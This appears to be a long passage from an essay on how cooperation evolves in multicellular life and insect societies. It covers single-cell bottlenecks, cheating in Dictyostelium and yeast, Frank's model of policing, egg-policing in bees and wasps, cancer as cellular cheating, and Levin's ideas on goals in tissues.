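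Partners that now live or die together may not have started out cooperating. The National Research Council's *Collective Behavior* (2015) mentions research suggesting that mitochondria may once have been parasites. On that view, their interests aligned with those of their host cells only after they could no longer leave.

### Why start again from one cell?

Almost every animal begins as a single fertilised egg. This takes time, since an elephant has to build trillions of cells from one, but it limits the damage that selfish cells can do.

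Suppose a group of 100 cells contains 10 mutant cheats, which benefit from the others' work and do none themselves. If the group reproduces by releasing single cells, about one daughter group in ten will consist entirely of cheats, and the rest will have none. The all-cheat groups will do badly because they have nobody to exploit. If the parent instead releases random clumps of ten cells, about two-thirds of the clumps will contain at least one cheat, and nearly all of those will also contain cooperators to exploit. Starting each group from a single cell therefore puts cheats at a disadvantage in every generation, because it separates them from the cooperators they would exploit.

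Starting life as a single cell may have first evolved for a reason other than this benefit. In *Experimental evolution of an alternating uni- and multicellular life cycle*, Ratcliff, Herron and colleagues (2013) selected *Chlamydomonas* for clustering. The clusters that evolved reproduced by releasing single swimming cells. The researchers calculated that releasing single cells would maximise the number of offspring even without conflict among cells, because a cluster can make more offspring if each is small. Protection of later generations from cheats would then have been a side effect.

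### Families against gatherings

If a shared origin is so important, groups that form when cells stay together after division should have evolved further toward becoming organisms than groups that form when separate cells gather. Fisher tested this in a 2013 study with Charlie Cornwallis and Stuart West. They collected data on 168 species. In 149 of them, cells stay together and form clonal groups. In the other 19, cells gather, so a group may contain several strains.

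They asked whether each species is obligately multicellular, meaning it can't complete its life cycle without forming a group. They also compared four measures of how much cells cooperate, accounting for how the species are related.

| Measure | Clonal groups compared with gathered groups | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages that became obligately multicellular | 9 of 12, against 0 of 5 | Yes |
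| Number of cell types | About six times as many | Yes |
| Chance of having sterile cells | About twice as high | Yes |
| Share of cells that are sterile, where any are | About three times as high | No |
| Number of cells in the group | About 100 times as many | No |

There are only 17 lineages, but if obligate multicellularity had arisen in nine of them at random, the chance that all nine would be clonal is under 1%. The two differences that were not significant are large, and may have missed significance because there were few gathering lineages.

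The comparison can't fully separate relatedness from other effects of growing from one cell. Cells with a shared developmental history may also coordinate more easily, for example by becoming different types in the right places. Fisher replies that this explains how cells specialise, but selection must still favour specialisation. That is true, but lineages whose bodies form when separate cells gather could still have evolved no further because their cells coordinate poorly. Separating the two explanations requires experiments that change relatedness without changing the rest of the life cycle.

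### Amoebae that die to make a stalk

*Dictyostelium discoideum* is a soil amoeba that hunts bacteria and normally lives alone. When food runs out, amoebae crawl together and form a fruiting body, a thin stalk with a ball of spores on top. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa et al., 2023) reports that about 80% of the cells become spores and the other 20% die while forming the stalk, which raises the spores and helps them disperse. The stalk cells arguably lose more than the cells that die between an embryo's fingers, because they could have become spores.

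Amoebae from different strains can join the same fruiting body, and a strain that puts less than its share of cells into the stalk gets more of them into the spores. Strains rarely have this chance in nature. In *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007) found an average relatedness of about 0.98 in wild fruiting bodies. In Frank's model, where selfishness settles at 1 − r, selfishness would then be only about 0.02. Gilbert, Foster and colleagues also tested a laboratory mutant that exploits other strains but can't make a fruiting body by itself. The mutant spread at low but not high relatedness, and they found no such mutants in the wild.

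Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011) removed the protection of high relatedness to see whether new cheats would evolve. They started 24 lines from one laboratory clone. In each round, they spread a million spores on a plate and let them hatch, feed and form fruiting bodies. They then collected the new spores and mixed them thoroughly for the next round. A new mutant therefore had mostly non-mutants for neighbours, and could exploit them.

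After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor, meaning they produced more than their share of the spores when the two were mixed. All the ancestor's clones could form a fruiting body alone, but on average 31% of the clones in an evolved line could not, and in one line 69% could not. When the researchers mixed non-fruiting clones with the ancestor, total spore production fell as the proportion of these clones rose.

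Walker and colleagues later tested whether the non-fruiting mutants had spread by cheating or because they were better at something else, such as catching bacteria. They evolved other amoebae at low relatedness but moved them to fresh plates every 48 hours, before they could gather. In more than 2,000 clones from these lines, they found none that had completely lost the ability to form fruiting bodies, although about 3% made misshapen ones. This suggests that the earlier mutants had an advantage only when there were fruiting bodies to exploit, though the comparison isn't exact because the new lines came from three wild strains. The researchers also sequenced the original lines and found mutations in the same gene, *grlG*, in 14 of the 24. This is unlikely to be chance, but only mutations in one half of the gene were associated with a loss of fruiting.

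In *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) directly compared high and low relatedness in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*. One variant could fuse with other individuals and the other could not. Cooperation remained high in the lines that could not fuse. It declined in every line that could, and their spore yield fell to about a third of its original level. Poor coordination among unrelated cells that gather can't explain this result, because the fungus's cells stay together as it grows.

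However, low relatedness doesn't always favour cheats. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) mixed eight wild strains of *Dictyostelium* and followed them for ten social generations. One strain took over all twelve populations at high relatedness, while three strains were most common at low relatedness. Cheating did not explain this difference, although the researchers had expected it to. Strains also differ in other ways that affect their success.

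*Dictyostelium* has not made a major transition, because its amoebae can live and divide alone for many generations. Yet some of them die forming its stalk, so cells can evolve to die for a group that is not yet an organism.

### Yeast that evolved into snowflakes

Brewer's yeast normally grows as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) let the yeast settle for a short time each day and moved only what had sunk to the bottom into fresh liquid. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to survive. Zimmer reports in *Watching bodies evolve* that after two months, all ten flasks contained snowflake-shaped clusters of hundreds of cells.

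The first step towards multicellularity was small. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that losing one gene, *ACE2*, leaves daughter cells attached to their mothers, and that the resulting snowflake-shaped clusters can appear in as little as a week. A cluster grows until crowding strains the bonds between its cells, and a branch breaks off and grows into a new cluster. All the cells in the branch descend from the one at its base, so the cells in a new cluster are usually genetically identical. The branching shape gives snowflake yeast the genetic benefit of starting from a single cell, although the yeast has evolved no defence against cheats.

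According to *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, settling is a convenient way to select for size, which predators or harsh conditions might also favour. It isn't meant to imitate any particular danger in nature. Clusters also evolved in a dairy yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, whose line separated from that of brewer's yeast about 100 million years ago. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* reports that they appeared in all ten populations within about 70 generations under the same kind of selection, although single-celled free-riders persisted beside them.

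Ozan Bozdag and colleagues continued daily selection for 600 rounds, or about 3,000 generations, and reported the results in 2023. In populations that could not use oxygen, clusters became about 20,000 times larger, big enough to see without a microscope, and about 10,000 times tougher. The cells had grown longer and the clusters' branches had become entangled, so clusters held together even after many bonds between cells broke. In 2025, Kai Tong and colleagues traced part of the change to a doubling of the whole genome, which arose within the first 50 days and made the cells larger and longer.

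Yeast can also form groups by gathering, so the two life cycles can be compared in strains that are otherwise genetically alike. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* describes an experiment with 20 populations of snowflakes and 20 of a strain whose free cells stick together. Both spent 24 weeks under selection for fast growth and fast settling, and both improved. The gathering yeast improved mostly because its cells grew faster, while the snowflakes improved mostly because their groups survived better. Fisher's comparison would lead us to expect this difference.

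### Was the early cell death a sacrifice?

In the original experiment, more yeast cells died by apoptosis as the clusters became larger. Dead cells made weak points where branches could break off, so clusters with more dead cells produced more offspring. Ratcliff and colleagues saw this as a simple division of labour, in which some cells die so that the cluster can reproduce. If they are right, sacrifice for the group can evolve within weeks of the first groups forming.

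*Aspects of Multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae Yeast* reviews evidence indicating that the death rate evolved along with cluster size and was not a direct effect of it, as it would be if cells in large clusters died simply because food couldn't reach them. But clusters can reproduce without any deaths, since crowding alone will eventually break a branch. Deaths also lead to smaller clusters, which sink more slowly and are less likely to survive the daily selection.

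In *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity*, Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014) modeled how a higher death rate could still be beneficial. Cells in the middle of a snowflake soon run out of room to divide. If some cells die and branches break off sooner, the remaining cells have more space, and the total number of cells can end up higher. The dying cells would then be helping their clones, as Hamilton's rule allows. The model shows that selection could have raised the death rate for this reason, but not that it did. A stronger test would change the death rate in otherwise identical clusters and count their descendants.

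We also don't know how much we can learn about the first multicellular organisms from yeast. Brewer's yeast has multicellular ancestors, so *Aspects of Multicellularity in Saccharomyces cerevisiae Yeast* describes its clusters as a reversion. The yeast may have kept useful genes from those ancestors, and its single cells could already undergo apoptosis before the experiment began. *Chlamydomonas*, which has no known multicellular ancestor, also evolved clusters, so reversion can't fully explain grouping. The deaths are harder to interpret, because selection may only have made an existing process more frequent.

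### What came before the first groups?

Accounts of multicellularity usually begin with cells that stay attached or gather. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz and Qi Chen propose an earlier step, described in a Caltech article. According to their Asymmetric Initiation Hypothesis, molecules, internal structures or tension first became unevenly distributed inside a single cell, perhaps because other cells were pressing on it. This unevenness would have given parts of the cell different roles, and later helped cells stick together and specialise. In support, they cite archaea, single-celled microbes, some of which form tissue-like structures when squeezed.

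The archaea show that pressure can produce an ordered arrangement of cells, but they do not show that animals or plants began this way. The hypothesis also concerns what cells could do, and does not explain why selection would favour a cell that stopped dividing. It and the account based on relatedness could therefore both be true.

Two computer models deal with selection more directly. *Group-selection via aggregative propagule-formation enables cooperative multicellularity* models a life cycle like that of *Dictyostelium* and finds that cooperation can last even in groups formed when separate cells gather. This is compatible with Fisher's results, because the lineages in her study that form groups this way do cooperate, but none has become obligately multicellular.

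*Adaptive evolutionary trajectories in complexity* examines why some lineages go back to single cells. In its model, cells face a recurring stress and can form groups in which some cells become a protected type. Mutations that made grouping or specialising less of a burden tended to preserve these groups, while mutations that helped cells grow faster or survive better tended to return the population to single cells. Because early mutations could lock a population into living in groups, the order of mutations also mattered, and two populations that began alike and faced the same stress could end up living differently.

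## What stops cells and insect workers from exploiting the group?

Much of what looks like sacrifice for the group may be restraint that others impose. A honeybee worker can't mate, but she can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. She almost never does, and when she does, other workers usually eat the egg within a day. Similarly, in an animal's body, immune cells or a cell's own machinery will often destroy a cell that starts dividing when it shouldn't.

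### Policing among strangers

In the shared-resource model described earlier, selfishness settles at 1 − r, so a group of distant relatives should waste most of its shared resource. Yet some genetically mixed groups work well. Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, argued that self-restraint among relatives is not enough to explain these groups. He added a second trait, policing, the effort a member puts into suppressing selfishness in its group.

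Let a be one member's policing, ā the group's average, and c the cost of policing. As before, y is a member's selfishness and ȳ the average. In a later version of the model, from Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a member's fitness is

w = (1 − ca)[ā + (1 − ā)(y/ȳ)][1 − (1 − ā)ȳ],

if being selfish costs nothing in itself. The first factor is what remains after the member has paid for its policing. The second is its share of the resource, because members divide a proportion ā equally and compete only for the rest. The third is what the group produces, which only unsuppressed selfishness reduces. With no policing, the formula turns back into the earlier one.

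Suppose a gene makes its carriers police a little in a group where nobody else does. For each unit of policing, a carrier loses c(1 − y). The group's average policing rises by r, which saves the carrier ry. Since selfishness has settled at 1 − r, the cost is cr and the gain is r(1 − r), so policing spreads when

r < 1 − c.

Low relatedness therefore helps policing to get started, because an unrelated group wastes so much that even expensive policing pays.

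In a group of ten strangers with r = 0.1 and c = 0.2, each member gets 0.1 without policing. If one member polices at a level of a = 0.5, the group's average is 0.05 and each of the others gets 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.145. The member that polices loses a tenth of that and gets 0.13. This is less than its neighbours get but more than it would get by doing nothing, so its policing is not altruism in the biologists' sense. With c = 0.2, selection keeps favouring more policing until a is 1 for everyone. Each member then gets 0.8, compared with the 0.55 that full sisters get from self-restraint alone. In a group with r = 0.9 and the same c, policing would not spread, because members already get 0.9 each.

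Once policing is complete, every member gets the same share and can gain more only by raising the group's output. This gives the ten strangers a common interest without making them more closely related.

Policing can restrain cells and insect workers without making them less selfish. In Frank's model, at a policing level of 0.5, the stable level of selfishness for strangers rises from 0.9 to about 1.6, because members compete harder for the part of the resource still open to competition. If policing then suddenly stopped, the group would produce nothing. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose internal pressure is harmless at depth but bursts it at the surface. If selfish effort also harms the member making it, very effective policing reduces that effort, because the member would suffer the harm and gain nothing.

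Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, used explicit genetic models to compare half and full siblings and found that higher relatedness strengthened selection for policing. In Frank's formula, too, the gain ry grows with r if y stays the same. But in the genetic models, more competition also strengthened selection for policing, so less related groups could end up policing more when competition and policing affected each other.

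### Why would a worker eat her sister's egg?

Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) collected trials in which researchers tracked the survival of eggs in the nest. In one set of honeybee trials, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs survived for 24 hours, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs. A worker-laid egg was therefore about 1.5% as likely to survive as a queen-laid egg, which makes the policing about 98.5% effective.

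Relatedness gives honeybee workers a reason to do this. A worker's relatedness to her brothers is 1/4. If the queen mated with n males who fathered equal shares of the brood, the worker's relatedness to a sister's son is 1/8 + 1/(4n), which is 3/8 for one mate, 1/4 for two and 0.15 for ten. (Frank's figures are twice as large, which doesn't affect the comparison.) Honeybee queens mate with about ten males, so a worker gains by replacing a nephew with a brother, though she would lose if the queen had mated only once.

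But workers also police in some species whose queens mate once, such as the European hornet. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, stressed another advantage of policing, that colonies work better when workers don't spend their time reproducing. Their comparison of 50 species found that relatedness had no effect on whether males were the sons of workers or of queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, describe a comparison of 90 species that did find an effect. In species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, 0.14% of adult males were workers' sons, compared with 14% in the other species. They accept that much of the variation remains unexplained, so both advantages probably matter.

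Ratnieks and Wenseleers also calculate how many workers would lay if nobody stopped them. Suppose e workers lay eggs and w work. One more layer would replace about 1/e of the colony's males with her own sons, and the colony would lose about 1/w of its output. In a large colony without policing, workers produce most of the males. A son then counts as 1 to his mother, and a sister or nephew counts as R, the relatedness among workers. The layer gains (1 − R)/e and loses 2R/w, and these are equal when the proportion of workers who lay is

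(1 − R)/(1 + R).

The predicted share of workers that lay eggs is 14% if the queen mates once, 33% if she mates twice and 54% if she mates ten times. It never reaches 100% unless relatedness (R) is zero, because a colony in which every worker laid would starve. Relatedness alone can't explain why fewer than one worker in a thousand lays in a real honeybee colony with a queen.

### Ten species with and without a queen

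If policing is the missing factor, fewer workers should lay eggs in species where policing is more effective. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in the honeybee and nine species of wasp. They dissected workers to see how many had active ovaries, in colonies with a queen and in colonies that had lost theirs. When the queen is lost, policing stops and workers raise a last batch of males before the colony dies. The table below shows six of the species, and its last column is calculated from the formula above.

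| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, with queen | Workers laying, no queen | Predicted without policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36% | 54% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 32% | 37% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% | 32% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 12% | 19% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 8% | 17% |
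| Asian paper wasp | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32% | 26% | 14% |

In colonies with a queen, fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective (a correlation of −0.94). More workers laid eggs in species where workers were more closely related (0.82), the opposite of what we would expect if their altruism were voluntary. This makes sense if less closely related workers police each other more strictly. In colonies without a queen, however, fewer workers laid eggs where relatedness was higher (−0.79).

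Ten species are a small sample, and the paper wasp is an outlier, but the pattern holds without it. Among the other nine species, fewer than 3% of workers laid eggs in the four where policing was at least 98% effective, and more than 5% did in each of the other five.

The comparison between colonies with and without a queen is harder to interpret, because losing the queen changes other things besides policing. A colony that can't replace her has no future, so a worker gives up much less by laying eggs there than in a healthy colony. The Norwegian wasp also fits the theory poorly, because about 8% of its workers lay eggs whether or not there is a queen, even though policing destroys most of those eggs when she is present.

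Conflict over which larvae become queens also occurs in colonies that aren't dying. Most female bee larvae would pass on more genes as queens than as workers, and a model predicts that about 56% of honeybee larvae would become queens if they could. Only about 0.01% do, because adult workers give the rest too little food. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical closed cells, so adults can't use food to control which larvae become queens. The model predicts that 20% of females will become queens, and up to 20% do. The colony needs one or two a year, and workers soon kill the rest.

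Selection also favours ways to evade enforcement. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, some larvae in worker cells develop into dwarf queens instead of workers. Dwarf queens make up 86% of the queens reared but head only 22% of colonies. Some Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs smell like a queen's. Bumblebee workers sometimes kill the queen, their mother, who would otherwise eat the eggs they lay.

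### Cancer as cheating

A body contains so many cells, and copies its DNA so often, that some cells will acquire mutations that make them multiply at the body's expense. Cells therefore need policing, although Frank's model might suggest otherwise because they are far more closely related than the workers in a hive. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as a breakdown of five kinds of cooperation.

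| What cells in a healthy body do | What happens in cancer |
|---|---|
| Limit their division | Cells multiply without control |
| Die when damaged or no longer needed | Cells survive when they should die |
| Specialise in different work | Cells fail to specialise, or lose their specialisation |
| Share food and oxygen | Tumours draw in new blood vessels and take more than their share |
| Maintain the material around them | Cells break down that material and invade other tissue |

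Biologists say a cell cheats when it breaks rules that other cells follow and leaves more descendants as a result. The cell doesn't have a strategy, and its success is usually brief because its descendants die with the body. Selection among animals therefore favours bodies that suppress such cells, even though selection among the cells inside a body favours those that escape suppression.

Bodies have several layers of defence. Most adult cells can't divide freely, and even in skin and gut, which constantly replace their cells, stem cells and their immediate descendants do most of the dividing. A cell that escapes this limit still faces several checks on division, and if it begins to multiply anyway, it may enter senescence, in which it stays alive but no longer divides, or destroy itself. A tumour also has to break through a protein sheet called the basement membrane before it can invade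 its surroundings. Immune cells find and remove dangerous cells, although the inflammation they cause can help a tumour grow.

These layers are much stronger together than separately. If each of three defences failed in one cell in a thousand, and the failures were independent, all three would fail in only one cell in a billion. A body of ten trillion cells would still contain ten thousand such cells. Real failures are also not independent, because a single mutation can weaken several defences.

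By this reasoning, whales and elephants should get far more cancer than mice, because they have many more cells and live much longer. But their cancer rates are lower than their numbers of cells and cell divisions would suggest, which is known as Peto's paradox. One likely explanation is that selection strengthened defences against cancer as bodies grew larger, since a huge animal with a mouse's defences might die of cancer before it could breed. Size isn't the only thing that matters. Naked mole rats are small but long-lived rodents, and by 2015 researchers had examined more than 380 dead ones from laboratory colonies and found no malignant tumours. Comparisons between species need care, because post-mortems show how many animals had cancer when they died, which depends on how long they lived.

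Cells that stop cooperating with the body may start to cooperate with each other. Aktipis suggests that in advanced cancers, selection among clusters of tumour cells could favour cells that make growth factors their neighbours can use. Some cells might give up the ability to divide indefinitely and help the cells they came from.

### Does relatedness have to come first?

*Enforcement Is Central to the Evolution of Cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019) extends the argument from bees and bodies to all of life. A companion essay of the same title explains that cooperation at every level often relies on enforcement that is hard to detect. One example is how genomes suppress transposable elements, pieces of DNA that can copy themselves into new places.

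Chromosomes are a particularly good case because relatedness can't explain their cooperation. An animal gets one set from each parent, and the two sets usually come from unrelated individuals. When the animal makes eggs or sperm, each chromosome of a pair normally has an even chance of getting into any one of them. The biologist Egbert Leigh pointed out in the 1970s that a gene that can't improve on those odds can spread only by helping the animal to have more offspring. Genes that do beat the odds often have harmful effects, so selection favours genes elsewhere in the genome that suppress them.

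Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, accept that enforcement is central but object to how widely Ågren and colleagues use the word. They also want to distinguish influencing others by helping them from influencing them by harming them. Ågren and colleagues replied that neither objection has merit. But a broad definition makes their claim easier to confirm, because almost any group that has lasted will contain something that makes selfishness fail. It also groups together cases that work differently. Reef fish chase a cleaner fish that bites them instead of eating their parasites, and the cleaner then bites less, whereas a bee whose egg another worker has eaten may learn nothing from it.

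The rival view is that relatedness must come first. The inferred history of single mating in ants, bees and wasps, discussed earlier, supports this view. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, who discovered how much policing matters, also support it, having found little evidence that coercion started insect societies. The elaborate coercion seen in living species makes sense only in a colony that already has workers, so it probably evolved later. Ratnieks and Wenseleers add that if parents could have forced their offspring to become workers, eusociality should be more common than it is, because parents would gain from the help and a daughter who raised full siblings as productively as her own young would lose nothing by giving in.

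Frank doesn't think enforcement refutes kin selection either. In *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019), he told Reflections on Papers Past that theorists in the 1980s already knew that relatedness alone could not explain unity in mixed groups. In his view, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson later presented this familiar limit as a new challenge to the theory.

For insects, the evidence is consistent with close relatedness producing the first workers and policing later leading nearly all of them to refrain from laying eggs. This order isn't universal, because fair inheritance of chromosomes can unite genes from unrelated parents. Policing among unrelated members, as in Frank's group of strangers, gives each of them a fair share, but it doesn't explain why any of them would give up reproducing for the others.

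### What happens when the police leave?

When a honeybee colony loses its queen, policing stops, and about a month later more than a third of the workers have active ovaries. Under the test "what would make the agent stop?", much of their earlier restraint therefore counts as enforced, though the colony's bleak future may also have contributed to the change.

Few workers try to lay because policing destroys almost all their eggs, and selection favours workers who don't waste effort on laying them (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004). A worker can inherit a tendency not to lay while there is a queen without being able to foresee what would happen to her egg. She need not fear policing either, since it usually leaves the mother unharmed. If policing disappeared while queens remained, more workers would lay in later generations, until the proportion approached 54%.

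Restraint of this kind isn't cooperation for a shared purpose, because it lasts only as long as selfishness brings no advantage. The work that honeybees do is different, because selection favours it for helping their relatives to reproduce. Eating a worker's eggs stops her from having sons, but it doesn't make her forage or sting an intruder, and an idle worker who laid no eggs would escape this kind of policing. Policing makes work more advantageous by preventing workers from reproducing instead, but without relatedness they would have no evolutionary reason to do it.

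A damaged cell that destroys itself protects its clones without outside enforcement. This self-destruction fails only if the cell's own machinery fails. When an immune cell kills a tumour cell, the body benefits in much the same way, but the tumour cell has sacrificed nothing, because it would otherwise have kept dividing.

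## Do the cells of a body share a goal?

A damaged cell that destroys itself helps keep the body whole, but this doesn't tell us whether anything in the cell or the body aims to do so. The question is clearest in regeneration. If an axolotl, a kind of salamander, loses part of a leg, the stump regrows what is missing, wherever the cut was, and growth stops when the leg is complete. We might naturally say the cells were trying to make a leg, but no single cell has the length or shape of one, so it isn't obvious what could have been trying.

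### Three meanings of "goal"

A goal can be a *selected function*, the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait. It can be a *restored state*, which a system returns to after a disturbance, as a thermostat returns a room to 20 degrees. Or it can be a *represented aim*, a state that an agent has in mind and acts to bring about, such as the house an architect has drawn. A bee's sting has a selected function but doesn't restore a state. A thermostat restores a temperature but has no selected function or represented aim.

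Regrowing a leg probably has a selected function, since an axolotl with four legs does better than one with three. But selection can't have prepared animals for every injury that biologists devise. *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (Levin, 2019) describes several. When researchers put a tadpole's eyes and jaws in the wrong places, the organs move along abnormal paths and stop once they form a roughly normal frog's face. A salamander's tail grafted onto its flank slowly turns into something like a limb. Kidney tubules normally have about ten cells around their circumference, but if researchers make the cells enormous, a single cell bends around to form a tubule of the same diameter.

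In each case the route changes but the result stays much the same, as we would expect if the tissues were restoring a particular state. Levin uses "goal" in the engineer's sense, for a state that a feedback system works to bring about. A marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl, and few people would say it has a goal. The tissues fit Levin's definition better than the marble does, because they reach the same shape by quite different means. No one has shown that a cell represents a leg, and Levin's account doesn't depend on it.

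### Selves of different sizes

Levin proposes that the size of the goals a system can pursue marks the boundary of a self. Each system has what he calls a cognitive light cone, the region of space and time within which it can measure events and try to affect them. A tick's cone is tiny, while a dog's includes a good deal of the past but not events next month or in the next town. A lone cell regulates its own chemistry, but cells that exchange signals can regulate the shape of an organ.

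Many of these signals pass through gap junctions, channels that connect the insides of neighbouring cells. Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane because it keeps different amounts of charged particles inside and outside. Gap junctions let these particles pass directly between cells, so a change in one cell's voltage can alter the next cell's, and a cell deep in a tissue can respond to events at the tissue's edge. Cells can also open and close the junctions. Levin thinks this control is essential because cells must share enough to work together, but sharing everything would make them too alike to do different jobs.

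Groups of cells sometimes act as a unit. Frog embryos have to switch on different genes to the left and right of the midline so that the heart ends up on the correct side. If researchers disturb the earlier signals, it becomes random which genes a region switches on, but all the cells in that region switch on the same ones. Without coordination, the region would be a speckled mixture.

Levin holds that a tumour cell, which the previous section treated as a cheat, is no more selfish than a healthy one. In his view, both work only for themselves, but the healthy cell's self extends across the body, while the tumour cell's has shrunk to its own surface. This resembles group identification, in which the unit that acts changes from "I" to "we", although a cell can't think about a body the way Bram can think about the four farms. A larger self also doesn't remove the sacrifice that biologists count,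 because a cell that dies between an embryo's fingers leaves no descendants, however large we take its self to be.

The time dimension is also a problem, because a system can maintain something for a long time without having a long-term goal. Levin writes that human cells maintain organs for up to a hundred years, far longer than most of the cells live, and he treats this as a goal with a long horizon. But a thermostat that runs for a century only ever corrects the current temperature, and a tissue that repairs itself might likewise only correct its current condition.

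### Voltage and tumours in tadpoles

If cancer begins when a cell loses its connection to the larger network, disturbing the network should produce tumours and repairing it should prevent them. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tested whether repair prevents tumours in frog embryos. They injected one cell of each embryo, at the 16-cell stage, with the instructions for a cancer-causing gene. In some embryos they also injected a distant cell with the instructions for a channel that lets potassium out, which makes the inside of a cell more negative. The descendants of the two cells formed separate parts of the tadpole.

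Two of the cancer genes they used produce tumour-like growths in up to half of injected embryos. Like human tumours, the growths are acidic and short of oxygen, and they attract white blood cells. The table shows how much each treatment reduced the proportion of tadpoles with growths.

| Cancer gene | Treatment | Reduction | Embryos |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xrel3* | Potassium channel in distant cells | 34.9% (39.4% in a figure caption) | 225 |
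| *Gli1* | Potassium channel in distant cells | 29.4% | 292 |
| *KRAS* | Water high in chloride | 37.5% | 349 |

If 50 of every 100 tadpoles would have had growths, a 35% reduction leaves about 33 with growths. Tadpoles without growths often still contained plenty of the cancer gene's protein, so the treatment had not simply removed it.

Chloride also makes cells more negative, but the water reaches every cell, so the third result alone doesn't show an effect at a distance. A further experiment in *KRAS* embryos gives some evidence of one. High chloride alone reduced growths by 31.5%. When the researchers also added a natural chloride channel to cells away from the cancer gene, the reduction was 44.3%. When they added a disabled version of the channel there instead, chloride no longer had any effect.

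The voltage of distant, healthy cells affects whether a cell with a cancer gene forms a growth. Levin, Chernet and Fields (2015) found in *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* that gap junctions modulate this effect, which fits the idea of a network. But the mechanism that Chernet and Levin propose has no apparent target. In it, voltage changes how much butyrate, a small molecule probably made by the tadpole's bacteria, moves through a transporter in the cell membrane. Butyrate blocks an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. To show that the tissue was pursuing a goal, an experiment would have to show that the signal depends on how far the tissue is from its normal form.

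The effect of a voltage evidently depends on the tissue and on the voltages around it, so a more negative voltage doesn't always lead to normal growth. *The Bioelectric Code* describes experiments on flatworms cut in two. Making part of the worm less negative produced extra heads, not tumours, and making the worms more negative prevented normal heads from regrowing.

### When a neighbour's stress becomes your own

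Levin uses "stress" to mean the difference between a system's current state and the state it restores. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), he suggests how stress could make cells help each other. Cells use the same molecules to signal stress, so when these molecules spread from one cell to another, the second cell reacts as it would to a problem of its own.

Suppose a cell is out of place and its neighbour is in the way. Moving aside would raise the neighbour's stress by 1 and lower the misplaced cell's by 4. A neighbour that responds only to its own stress stays where it is. But if a fraction k of the other cell's stress leaks into it, moving changes the stress it responds to by 1 − 4k, so it moves when k is above a quarter. The same arithmetic applies to a player in a game who gives weight k to another player's payoff. The neighbour acts as if it cared about the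 other cell, but it has no such concern and can't tell whose stress it is relieving.

*Stress Sharing as Cognitive Glue for Collective Intelligences* (Shreesha and Levin, 2024) presents a computer model of this idea, in which shared stress coordinates cells as they build a body. Such a model can test whether sharing stress would help cells reach a shape. Finding out whether embryos do this requires experiments that block the leaking molecules without otherwise disturbing the cells.

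*The scaling of goals via homeostasis* (2022) reports a related simulation of how a tissue could come to have a target. Its cells began with small set points for their own metabolism. The tissues then evolved to solve the French flag problem, in which cells have to form three bands, like the flag's, according to their position. The evolved tissues spread stress from cell to cell to reach the pattern, recovered it after disturbances and kept it for a long time. This is good evidence that a tissue's ability to restore a state of the whole can evolve from its cells' ability to restore their own states. But the researchers chose the flag pattern, so it was their goal before it was the tissue's.

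### Simple units that begin to act as one

*An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, by Tissot, Levin and colleagues, uses an even simpler model. Each unit can take one of two actions and takes whichever reduces its stress. The units also influence the timing of one another's responses, much as pendulum clocks on a shared beam can synchronize. As their timing converges, groups of units suddenly begin to respond to outside stress the way single units did before, and become better at solving problems.

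Hi-Lo shows why timing could matter so much. When two units have both settled on Low, both lose if only one switches to High, but both gain if they happen to switch at the same time. Synchrony can therefore lead them to the outcome that team reasoners reach, although neither unit can ask what "we" should do.

Watson, Levin and Buckley (2022), in *Design for an Individual*, apply similar thinking to the major transitions. They look to the organised relationships between parts to explain what makes a new individual, and borrow from the study of neural networks, whose abilities lie mostly in their connections. The comparison is difficult because a brain belongs to one animal, which gains or loses as a unit, while the members of a collective each have their own gains and losses. Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, acknowledge this difference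 but argue that it is less sharp than it looks. They are probably right about the cells of one body, since nearly all of them can pass on their genes only through the body's eggs or sperm. Their argument would be harder to defend for a group whose members can leave.

### A goal that none of the parts has

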